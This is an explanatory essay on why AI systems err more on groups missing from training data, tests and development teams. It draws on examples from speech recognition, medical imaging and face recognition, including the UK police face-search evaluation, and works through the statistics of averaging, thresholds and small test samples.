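# Why AI failures concentrate on groups that developers and evaluators did not see

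## What it means for a group to be unseen

Systems that recognise faces, transcribe speech or read medical scans learn from examples, and they often make more errors on some groups of people than on others. The groups with the worst results are often unseen by the developers. A group is "unseen" here if few of its members' faces, voices or scans were in the training data, if nobody measured the system's performance on the group separately, or if nobody on the team belonged to the group or heard from it. Some of the resulting failures have lasted for years before anyone measured them.

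Voice assistants are a simple example. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States. A respondent on the Gulf Coast said that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, fails on most names with Black cultural roots and calls the wrong person. Someone in Atlanta noticed that people nearby who were not people of colour had no trouble with the same technology. In Tucson, one speaker wondered whether they were the only one who struggled, and another's first thought was always "what am I doing wrong".

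Such failures keep affecting the same people without anyone at the company noticing. When Siri calls the wrong cousin, the usage log may show only that a call was placed. Switching to another product may not help these users. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) points out that a person can try another model when one fails them, but has no alternative if every model does.

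### Three kinds of absence

A group can be missing from the examples a developer uses to train a model, from the examples used to test it, or from the staff, complaints and usage records through which the developer learns of problems after release. Suresh and Guttag (2019) drew much of this distinction in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. They thought the phrase "biased data" covered too many problems to help anyone fix them, and they separated a shortage of training examples from tests that do not represent the people who will use the system.

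The most familiar way for a group to be unseen is to have few or no examples in the training data, which makes what a model learns about that group less certain. Even in a perfectly representative sample, a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only 5% of the examples, and Suresh and Guttag expect the model to be less reliable for that group. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague tries the same remedy on a model that rates job candidates, but it doesn't help, because the problem is in the human ratings that the model learns to copy.

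A group can be scarce in the training data and still appear in the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which accompanied the language model, reports results in five African languages that are rare in internet text. The company built these tests with outside researchers. On one translated set of questions, the model answered 94.8% correctly in English and 65.8% in Yoruba. This 29-point gap is bad for Yoruba speakers, but because OpenAI published it, anyone can check whether the next model narrows it.

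Less obviously, a group can be unseen even when its members are in the test set, because their results are reported only as part of an overall average. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed studies of products that read medical scans. Comparing the sexes made sense in 453 of the studies. Of these, 366 recorded the patients' sex, and only 59 of those 366 reported how well the product did for each sex.

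A product can have a high average sensitivity, the share of sick patients whose disease it finds, and still miss many sick patients in one group. If the average sensitivity is S and a group makes up a share x of the sick patients, the lowest sensitivity the group can have is 1 − (1 − S)/x, or zero if that is negative, because in the worst case every miss falls on that group. Walston and colleagues apply this to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%, in studies where women averaged 47% of patients. Since 1 − 0.16/0.47 is about 0.66, the product could find disease in only 66% of sick women and still average 84% overall. For a group with a 14% share, the minimum is zero. The true sensitivities are probably much higher than these minimums, but the 84% average alone is not enough to rule them out.

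Often nobody can break the average down by group, because the group labels do not exist. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) recounts that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders' collection of demographic data to guard against deliberate discrimination, and that France collects no racial statistics. People may also have good reason to keep their sexual orientation out of a database. According to *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025), researchers often choose which groups to study based on the labels available. This favours race, which they can try to guess from a photograph, over sexual orientation and some disabilities.

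Some groups have no name. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a search for subgroups of patients on whom a detector of enlarged hearts did unusually well or badly. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the subgroups it found, a wider spread than across the groups in the patients' records. Part of the spread may come from differences in how common the condition was, but a developer who checked every group in the records would still have missed the largest gaps.

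A group's absence from the development team can cause failures even when there is plenty of data. *You don't know what you don't know* (Bock and Welle, 2014) reports that when YouTube launched a video upload app for Apple's phones, between 5 and 10% of the uploads were upside down. The developers were almost all right-handed and had designed the app for right-handed use, but people usually rotate a phone 180 degrees when they hold it in their left hand. More training data would not have fixed this. The developers presumably noticed the problem because upside-down videos are hard to overlook.

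### Minorities, disadvantaged groups and unseen groups

Left-handed people are a minority, though hardly a disadvantaged one in the usual sense. Women are not a minority, but tests have left them out anyway. The US government has used a female crash dummy for decades, but it is based almost entirely on a man's body, Fortune (2025) reported when officials announced a more lifelike design. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that women are 46% more likely than men to suffer a moderate or worse injury in a frontal crash.

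Tests of language models have had a similar gap. *WHBench* (2026), a set of 47 questions on women's health, exists because HealthBench, OpenAI's general test of health answers, does not target the mistakes models make on that subject. People had already been asking chatbots about their health for years when *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced what it called the first framework of its kind.

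Speakers of thinly tested languages are also numerous. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases that developers use to compare systems. Together the benchmarks cover 219 of the roughly 7,000 languages that people speak. The ten languages with the most digital text and data are tested on a median of 14 kinds of task. The 160 with the least are typically tested on one to three, and for the very poorest in data these are mostly translation and sorting text into categories. Tests of whether a model behaves safely in those languages barely exist. Models therefore have little text to learn from in the same languages where they are rarely tested.

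A disadvantaged group can also be well tested. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) draws on 53,231 images from MORPH, a mugshot collection widely used in face recognition research, and 42,620 of them show African Americans. The large number of mugshots is not a sign of privilege, but it lets researchers measure in detail the errors that face recognition makes on this group.

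### How to count errors

Face recognition software gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. A false positive is a reported match between two different people, and a false negative is a missed match between two photographs of the same person. In medicine, a false positive is reporting a disease the patient does not have, and a false negative is missing one the patient has.

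Suppose an engineer tries 100 pairs of photographs that show different people and 100 pairs that show the same person, with scores from 0 to 100. The results (invented, but typical in shape) might look like this:

| Threshold | False positives among 100 different-person pairs | False negatives among 100 same-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 1 | 14 |

Raising the threshold removes false positives but adds false negatives. No setting eliminates both as long as some strangers look more alike than some pairs of photographs of one person. The right setting depends on the use. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can type a code, but if a police search returns the wrong man, a detective may question him.

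Suppose the table describes group A, and group B's scores are 10 points higher on both kinds of pair. At a shared threshold of 70, group B gets the errors that group A would get at 60, which are 12 false positives and 2 false negatives, while group A gets 5 of each. The software tells people apart equally well in both groups, and a threshold of 80 for group B would give it 5 of each too. Krishnapriya and colleagues found differences in this direction between African American and white faces with all four matchers they tried. Asking whether a system "works worse" for a group is therefore not much use without specifying the type of error.

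Transcripts are scored differently because any word can be wrong. The standard measure is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. If a person says, "Please call my cousin Itzel after work today," and the software writes, "Please call my cousin it sell after work," one word is wrong ("it" for "Itzel"), one is added ("sell") and one is missing ("today"). Three errors in eight words give a word error rate of 37.5%.

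Word error rate gives every word equal weight. If the software had written "Edgar" for "Itzel" and got everything else right, the error rate would have been only 12.5%, but the phone would have called the wrong person. The measure also requires a transcript. Speakers of Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole may find that a system does not support their language at all, and *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that word error rate cannot capture this lack of support because there is no output to score.

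Averaging can also hide a group's errors. If 95 speakers out of 100 have a word error rate of 5% and the other five have 40%, and all of them talk for equally long, the average is 6.75%, which hides the fact that five people can barely use the product. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) criticises a real example, a Meta speech model whose developers scored it over an entire multilingual collection in which minority accents of English were a very small share.

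### Frequent errors and undetected errors

Discussions of these failures often conflate two claims, that unseen groups suffer more errors and that errors in unseen groups stay undetected for longer. Showing the first requires error rates for each group, while showing the second requires the dates when a failure began and when someone able to fix it found out, which are much harder to obtain.

Frequent errors can come to light immediately, as they did for Yoruba. A group's absence also does not always make errors frequent. One matcher that Krishnapriya and colleagues tested was trained on roughly five or six white people for every African American, yet it separated matching from non-matching pairs at least as well for African Americans as for white people. Similarly, NHTSA reports that the gap between women's and men's risk of dying in a crash is 18% overall but 2.9% in vehicles from 2015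 to 2020, even though the lifelike female dummy was still not part of the government's safety ratings in late 2025.

Errors can also stay hidden longer in one group even when its error rate is no higher than other groups'. Suppose a system fails on 5% of cases in each of two groups, and the test set has 2,000 cases from one group and 20 from the other. The engineers will see about 100 failures in the large sample, enough for a pattern to stand out. In the small sample they should expect one, which looks like bad luck, and the chance that they see none is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. If the failures in the two groups have different causes, the engineers will probably find the cause that affects the large sample and miss the other. Fixing only the cause they found will leave the group with the small sample with a higher error rate.

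A problem can go undetected even when it affects many people. Zolpidem, a sleeping pill best known as Ambien, had been on the US market for nearly 20 years when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved in 2013 to halve the recommended dose for women. Women clear the drug more slowly, and some still had enough in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. The FDA's *Questions and Answers* on the decision mention about 700 reports of impaired driving or road accidents. Many lacked the dose, the time the patient took it or the time of the accident, and the agency could not tell from them whether the drug was the cause. Blood tests and driving-simulator studies established that the drug could impair driving the next morning. Patients with high levels can be impaired while feeling fully awake, so they may not realize they have a problem to report.

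## Why errors arise and survive in unseen groups

An explanation of these failures has to cover both why a system makes more errors on an unseen group to begin with and why the errors are still there years later. A simple one has four premises:

1. Models make more errors on kinds of people they had few examples of.
2. Testing leads developers to remove only the errors that the tests reveal.
3. Tests reveal few errors in groups that they barely sample.
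4. Reports from users after release do not make up the difference.

If all of these are true, an unseen group starts with more errors than other groups and loses them more slowly. Even without the premise about training examples, a model that started out equally accurate for everyone would end up less accurate for the groups missing from its tests, as long as the other premises held.

Each premise needs different evidence. Showing that a shortage of examples causes errors requires varying a group's share of the training data while keeping everything else the same, because groups that differ in share usually differ in other ways too. Showing that developers remove only the errors their tests reveal requires error rates for successive versions of a system, both for groups in the tests and for groups outside them. The claim that tests reveal few errors in groups they barely sample is nearly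 a matter of arithmetic, so it mostly needs a count of who is in the test sets. The claim about user reports is the hardest to check, because it requires knowing what share of the people who experience a failure in each group report it, and people who give up on a product stop reporting altogether.

### What training optimises

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. If a group supplies a share p of the examples, the average is p × (the group's loss) + (1 − p) × (everyone else's loss). If p is 2%, halving the group's loss from 1.0 to 0.5 lowers the average by 0.01. Lowering everyone else's loss from 0.50 to 0.49 lowers it by 0.0098, so a small improvement for the majority reduces the average loss almost as much as a large one for the group.

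This matters most when a model is too small to learn everything. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and checked how many of the facts language models could recall. A model with 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 10 to 25% of the text, and its recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, recall was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Their explanation is that a small model lowers its average loss most by using its capacity to learn web text, until the biographies are common enough to be worth learning.

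Biographies are an extreme case, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's. A threshold like this seems less likely in speech recognition, because a regional accent shares most of its sounds with other accents. The result is more worrying for isolated facts, such as the names, places and dishes that matter mainly to one group.

For real groups, the effect of extra examples varies a lot. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) took partly trained models and trained them further on 11 equal-sized versions of each dataset, in which a group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the further training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training included none from that source. Neither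 the groups that were scarce at the start nor those with the worst results reliably gained the most from extra examples.

Alloula and colleagues think the difference depends on how far apart the model's internal representations of two groups are. If old and young chests look nearly the same to the model, what it learns from one carries over to the other. They prove a limited version of this for the case where further training changes only the model's last layer. So a shortage of examples probably hurts a group only if its inputs look different to the model from the plentiful ones. The experiments provide little evidence about groups that are entirely absent, since the models had already seen a random sample of the data before the further training began.

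Studies of balanced training data for faces also give mixed results. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports that models trained on two common face collections were much less accurate at classifying the gender of Black women than that of the majority groups. Training on a collection built for balance gave more even results but slightly lower overall accuracy. In *SynthFaces* (2026), a face matcher trained on a balanced set of computer-generated faces had error rates within about 1% of parity between racial groups on one benchmark, again with lower overall accuracy. Matchers trained on two other synthetic collections were already within about 6% and 10%. The collections also contain different pictures, so balance may not explain all of the improvement. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which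 balancing the number of people or images in the training data did not equalise accuracy across groups.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

Large models can fit every training example, including those from rare groups, and still fail on new examples from those groups. This is often because the model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in most cases and the wrong one in the rest.

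The standard demonstration comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Waterbirds usually appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, the model was almost perfect on the training images of every group. On new images it was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% of the time on its worst group. The training loss, even broken down by group, would not have revealed the problem.

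The same thing happened with a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men were the smallest group. A model that judged hair colour was 94.8% accurate on average but only 41.1% accurate on its worst group, which is worse than chance. Sagawa and colleagues then trained the model to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, with a strong penalty that kept it from fitting the training data perfectly. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 86.7%, and the average fell by only about one percentage point. But the method needs a group label on every training image, so it can't help a group that nobody thought to label.

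Ordinary tests often fail to expose shortcuts, because many different models can fit the same training data and get the same test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified when the data and the test don't determine which of these models it produces. In one of its examples, models that read photographs of the retina differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They did equally well on the usual test, but their performance diverged on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. An exploratory comparison of skin-condition models across skin types gave tentative evidence of the same problem.

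Newer models with similar overall scores can still differ widely on their worst groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that link images with text. It compared their scores on ImageNet, the standard test of recognising objects in photographs, with their scores on telling city cars from country cars. In the car test, the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can both point to the wrong answer. Three models that scored between 83 and 85% on ImageNet got 31%, 74% and 86% on their worst group of car pictures. These models differ in design and training data, so this is not underspecification in the strict 2020 sense, but someone choosing between them by ImageNet score still couldn't tell which would do badly on its worst group.

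### How testing can create a gap

Suppose two groups both start with a 10% error rate, and the developer tests on only one of them. Each round of testing and repair removes half of the tested group's errors and, incidentally, 5% of the untested group's errors. The last column gives the average error rate over all users if the untested group makes up 5% of them.

| Rounds of repair | Tested group | Untested group | Average |
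|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 7.7% | 0.7% |

After k rounds, the remaining error rate is e(1 − d)^k, where e is the starting error rate and d is the share of errors that each round removes. After five rounds, the untested group has about 25 times the error rate of the tested one, although both groups started at the same rate. The untested group's error rate has fallen a little. The average error rate looks excellent, but more than half of the remaining errors now fall on the untested group, which is 5% of users. At this pace, that group would need 68 rounds to reach the error rate that the tested group reached in five.

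The formula leaves out several complications. In practice, repairs get harder as the easy errors run out, so d usually shrinks. Repairs may be unable to reduce some errors below a certain level. Tests may also include a few members of a group, which puts that group between the two columns.

The most important omission is probably that new versions bring new errors. Suppose each round also adds half a percentage point of new errors in both groups. Error rates then settle where additions and removals cancel, at the number of new errors divided by d. For the tested group that is 0.5/0.5, or 1%. For the untested group it is 0.5/0.05, or 10%, so this group never improves. Tests catch an increase in errors only in the groups they include. Metzger and colleagues compared 16 speech recognition systems and found that such increases were usually larger for minority accents.

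### Some inputs are harder

A sceptic could argue that gaps exist because some inputs are harder for physical reasons. A pulse oximeter, for instance, estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment affects how much light gets through. Collecting more examples or testing more often would not change this effect.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that no model could avoid with the information it has, bias is the error that comes from what this type of model can't fit, and variance is the error that comes from training on a limited sample. More examples reduce the variance. As the number of examples n grows, a group's error tends to follow αn^(−β) + δ, where α and β describe how much error more data can remove and how fast, and δ is the error that remains however much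 data is added.

For example, suppose β is 0.5, so that four times as many examples halve the removable part of the error. A group has an error rate of 12% with 1,000 examples and 8% with 4,000. The removable part has therefore fallen from 8 points to 4, and the floor is 4%. If other groups have the same floor, this group just needs more data. If their floor is 1%, a gap of 3 points will remain however much data the developer collects. Chen and colleagues admit that the floor is hard to estimate in practice, because the removable part dominates at realistic sample sizes.

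Error floors do seem to differ between groups in real data. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses US census records to predict income from one fact at a time, and in North Dakota age was roughly ten times more predictive for non-white workers than for white workers. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that if a task is irreducibly harder for one group, no method can make performance equal without a trade-off. This result is correct but easy to misuse, because it takes the difficulty as given, and a developer can often reduce the difficulty with another measurement or a better sensor. When noise causes the gap, Chen and colleagues recommend collecting more facts about each person instead of making the model worse for the group with the lower floor.

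Lighting is one physical cause that people can change. Pangelinan and colleagues compared pairs of mugshots showing the same woman, and found that face recognition software gave lower similarity scores to white women than to African American women. When they chose pairs whose two photographs differed little in brightness, and by the same amount in both groups, the gap between the groups' scores shrank by up to 46.8%. Selecting pairs by how brightness varied across the face shrank it by up to 57.6%. In at least 2,197 of the 10,941 photographs of white women, a quarter or more of the facial skin was nearly pure white, which wipes out detail. A photographer could have prevented much of this by adjusting the exposure.

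A group's higher error rate is probably due to physical difficulty if it levels off above everyone else's no matter how many examples the developer collects, but falls with a better sensor or better lighting. If more examples alone close the gap, physical difficulty is the wrong explanation. Physical difficulty can explain why errors are frequent but not why they go unnoticed, since a test that includes the harder group has more failures to detect.

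### Repairs can spread

The selection model's result depends entirely on the assumption that repairs hardly help the untested group. If each round removed 40% of that group's errors instead of 5%, its error rate after five rounds would be 0.8%, and few people would worry about the difference from 0.3%.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows mathematically that when two groups share a model, data from either can improve it for both, although the same remaining inaccuracy can harm one group more than the other. The chest X-ray model that Alloula and colleagues studied is close to the ideal case, because examples from one age group worked just as well for the other.

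Improvements in image recognition can benefit some regions more than others. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models, from early ones to the best of the time, on household objects from around the world. On the Dollar Street collection, models with better ImageNet scores were more accurate for both Europe and Africa, but accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe. The gap between the regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. On a second collection, GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates everywhere.

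So improvements do spread, sometimes almost fully and sometimes at about half strength. In the selection model, half strength means removing 25% of the untested group's errors per round, which leaves an error rate of 2.4% after five rounds instead of 7.7%. That is still more than seven times the tested group's 0.3%. The translation is loose because Richards and colleagues measured points of accuracy, not the share of errors removed. Still, the 5% figure looks too pessimistic for these models, even if the direction is right. A developer could measure the spread by repairing a system with one group's data and checking another group whose results played no part in the repair. If errors fell by the same proportion in both, testing on only one group would do little harm.

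### Whether scale closes the gaps

Many developers expect larger models and more data to solve the problem without any special effort. Gu and colleagues' results partly support this, since larger models began to learn the biographies when these made up a smaller share of the text. The best evidence for this view comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025), which compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion different pairs of images and text, with the same total computation. With more data, the largest model's error rate fell only from 25.6 to 24.9% on ImageNet, but from 59.1 to 53.7% at working out where a Dollar Street photograph came from. Performance also improved more in languages that are scarce on the web than in common ones.

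Other gaps hardly changed. When the models had to name the objects in Dollar Street photographs, the accuracy gap between income levels fell from 33.0 to 32.1 points for the largest model and rose from 29.8 to 30.4 for the middle-sized one. Wang and colleagues describe the overall pattern as an improvement, but that seems to overstate the change in the income gap.

Increasing model size alone looks less promising. Among the models Sarridis and colleagues tested that differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the worst group of car pictures. The individual results split almost evenly between gains and losses, so size probably has no reliable effect here. The models had at most 3.6 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently. For language models, *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) reports that increasing size improved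 protection much more for highly visible groups than for rarely represented ones.

The choice of data mattered more. With roughly 2 billion training examples, models trained on a carefully filtered set averaged 79% on the worst group of car pictures, while those trained on an unfiltered set averaged 54%. Yet Wang and colleagues found that common quality filters made models worse on tests of cultural diversity, because the filters removed pictures from less familiar settings. A filter can evidently reduce one kind of shortcut while making another group rarer in the data, and developers can't tell from an overall score which has happened.

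Adding only data or parameters does not always help the worst-served groups improve as fast as the average. Scarce languages at least kept pace in the DeepMind experiment, but the worst-served groups did not in the comparisons by income or on the car pictures. Deliberate changes to the data have worked more dependably. Richards and colleagues cut the regional gap by over two-thirds on both of their collections by retraining only a model's last layer on more representative pictures. Wang and colleagues raised seven scarce languages, including Maori and Telugu, to 1% of the training data each, which markedly improved results in those languages and slightly worsened them in the common ones. They left out an eighth language from their multilingual test, Cusco Quechua, because their language-detection method did not support it.

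## Face recognition and the scores that hid its errors

Developers of face recognition often sum up a system's errors in one overall rate, which can fall while a small group's error rate rises sharply. Suppose a system fails on 20% of people in a group that makes up 2% of its users, and on 1% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1%, or 1.38%. An update then cuts the majority's error rate to 0.5% but raises the small group's to 30%. The overall rate becomes 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or 1.09%. This is about a fifth lower than before, so a developer who looks only at the overall rate will release the update.

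If a group makes up a share x of users, the overall error rate falls whenever x times the rise in the group's error rate is less than (1 − x) times the fall in everyone else's. At a 2% share, a one-point fall for the majority offsets a 49-point rise for the group. The update in the example could have raised the group's error rate to 44% and still slightly lowered the overall rate.

### How little a clean result proves

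Testing the group separately solves this problem only if the test includes enough of its members. Suppose a system handles all 20 tested members of a group correctly. If its true error rate on the group is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. So by the usual 95% standard, 20 cases without a failure rule out only error rates above about 14%.

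If a test of n cases finds no errors, the highest error rate p consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 cases it gives 15%, slightly above the exact answer, and it becomes more accurate as n grows.

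By this rule, to rule out an error rate above 1% in a group, a developer needs to test about 300 of its members and see no failures. If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample would need about 15,000 people to include that many. Recruiting 300 members of the group directly would cost much less.

Ten photographs of one woman are not ten independent cases, though. If something about her face makes the software confuse her with other people, the software will probably make that mistake with several of the photographs. A test with many images of few people can therefore provide much less evidence than the number of images suggests.

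### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made these gaps widely known. It audited three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, a collection that researchers used to test face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in three African and three Nordic countries, and darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of it.

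All three products did far worse on these women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the products after the companies had seen the results, and also tested products from two other companies.

| Company | Overall error, 2018 audit | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 audit | Darker-skinned women, 2018 audit | Darker-skinned women, 2019 audit |
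|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

The overall figure depended heavily on the mix of people in the test. IBM's product also misclassified 12.0% of darker-skinned men and 7.1% of lighter-skinned women. If the test had used IJB-A's mix of people, the same error rates would have produced an overall error of about 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

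The three companies in the first audit cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points, and afterwards all three did better than the two companies being audited for the first time. This suggests that the publicity prompted the improvement, though five companies are too few to rule out that the three would have improved anyway. Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are, so *Gender Shades* alone could not show whether face matching had the same problem.

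In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (December 2019), Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US standards institute NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, drawn from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. When the software had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, and usually two to five times as common for women as for men. False negatives varied much less, typically by a factor below three.

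The algorithms also differed greatly. Some that search a whole database had no detectable gap in false positives, and for some others, where the developer was based seemed to matter. A buyer in 2019 could therefore have chosen a system with a small gap, but only by looking at the results for each group.

The best-performing system as of March 2025 still produced false positives 358 times as often for women over 65 from West Africa as for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe, according to a Federation of American Scientists comparison cited in CaraComp's article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The federation is a policy research organisation, and CaraComp sells face comparison software. NIST uses these demographic categories in its continuing tests. The ratio compares extreme groups, and it doesn't show how often the errors happen. The women's rate would be about one in 2,800 if the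 men's were one in a million, but about one in 28 if the men's were one in 10,000, which would make the system useless for these women in many settings.

### A nearly perfect score in the UK

UK police forces share the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, the database gained a face search in 2013 and its current algorithm, made by Cognitec, in 2021. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a phone. The software compares it with about 19 million police photographs of people in custody and lists the most similar.

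Police ran 3,360 of these searches in 2014, nearly 20,000 in 2021 and 85,000 in 2022, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Liberty Investigates is the journalism unit of Liberty, a human rights group that has supported a legal challenge to police face recognition. By late 2025, the Home Office put the number of searches at around 25,000 a month.

The independent test is *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The laboratory used 3,914 photographs of 401 volunteers, whom the Metropolitan Police had recruited from its youth cadets and through agencies for actors and extras. It searched for these volunteers among about 180,000 reference images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, in equal numbers for Asian, Black and white women and men.

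In 3,513 searches, the reference images included another photograph of the same volunteer. The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 searches and second in two, and it could not process the remaining picture. A police force could fairly describe this as more than 99.9% accurate. But every search had a correct answer in the database, so the figure does not measure false positives that might lead police to an innocent person.

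To measure those, the laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people whose own photographs it had removed. Any candidate who scored above the threshold was then a false positive. The results depended heavily on the threshold and on who was in the picture:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
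| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.8, few people faced a false positive rate close to the overall 2.7%. Searches for white people hardly ever produced a false match, while about one in ten searches for Black women did. Breaking the results down by race alone would still have hidden much of the disparity, because the 5.5% rate for Black subjects combines 9.9% for women with 0.4% for men.

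The overall rate also depends on the mix of people searched for. At a threshold of 0.7, the laboratory calculated that 34% of searches for absent people would return someone if all six groups were equally common, but 13% would if the searches followed the mix of people whom police arrest. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the wrongly returned top candidates. White men make up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of those candidates.

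Setting a separate threshold for each group would only partly solve the problem. Asian subjects had more false positives than white subjects at a threshold of 0.8, but the software also found the right person more often for them at 0.9 (97.9% against 91.3%). Their scores seem to be higher overall, so a higher threshold for Asian faces would remove much of the difference. Black subjects also had more false positives than white subjects at 0.8, but at 0.9 the software found the right person less often for them (86.9%, and 83.0% for Black men). For Black subjects as a whole, the software seems to be worse at separating matching from non-matching photographs, which changing the threshold can't fix.

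### What the laboratory could not measure

The volunteers' photographs were much better than many police images, such as stills from security cameras. Lighting and background varied in most of the photographs, but the faces were entirely in view and the photographers discarded blurred pictures. The laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality, so the same threshold may produce different error rates in real use.

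The number of searches also overstates the size of the test. The 60 Black women supplied roughly ten photographs each, which produced about 590 searches. If those searches had been independent, the margin of uncertainty (the standard error) around their 9.9% rate would have been about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory reports 2.6 points, which corresponds to about 130 independent searches. The gap between Black women and Black men is still far too large to be due to chance, but the claim that false positives are "100 times" as common for one group as for another is less certain, because the 0.04% rate for white subjects probably reflects a single false positive.

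The same caution applies to results of zero. White men had no false positives at 0.8 in roughly 840 searches, so the rule of three would put the upper limit on their false positive rate at about 0.4%. But those searches involved only 86 men. If the rule is applied to men instead of searches, up to 3.5% of white men could have a face that would produce a false match.

The study that revealed the errors for Black women gives no separate results for another 24 volunteers, who described their ethnicity as mixed or other. The laboratory chose the Asian, Black and white groups because they are the largest in the population and in arrest records. Even if none of the 24 had produced a false match, the upper limit on their false match rate would have been around 12%.

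The test's reference images also differ from the national database, which is about 100 times larger and so gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The database is also unlikely to have equal numbers of photographs from each group. If it resembles the arrest figures, it has roughly 190,000 photographs of Black women and 13 million of white men, whereas the test had 30,000 of each. Real searches would then turn up more lookalikes in both groups, but the increase would be far greater for white men. At a given threshold, false positives may therefore be more common for everyone than they were in the test, and the gap between groups may be narrower, but only a test on the real database could confirm this.

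### A higher threshold for one month

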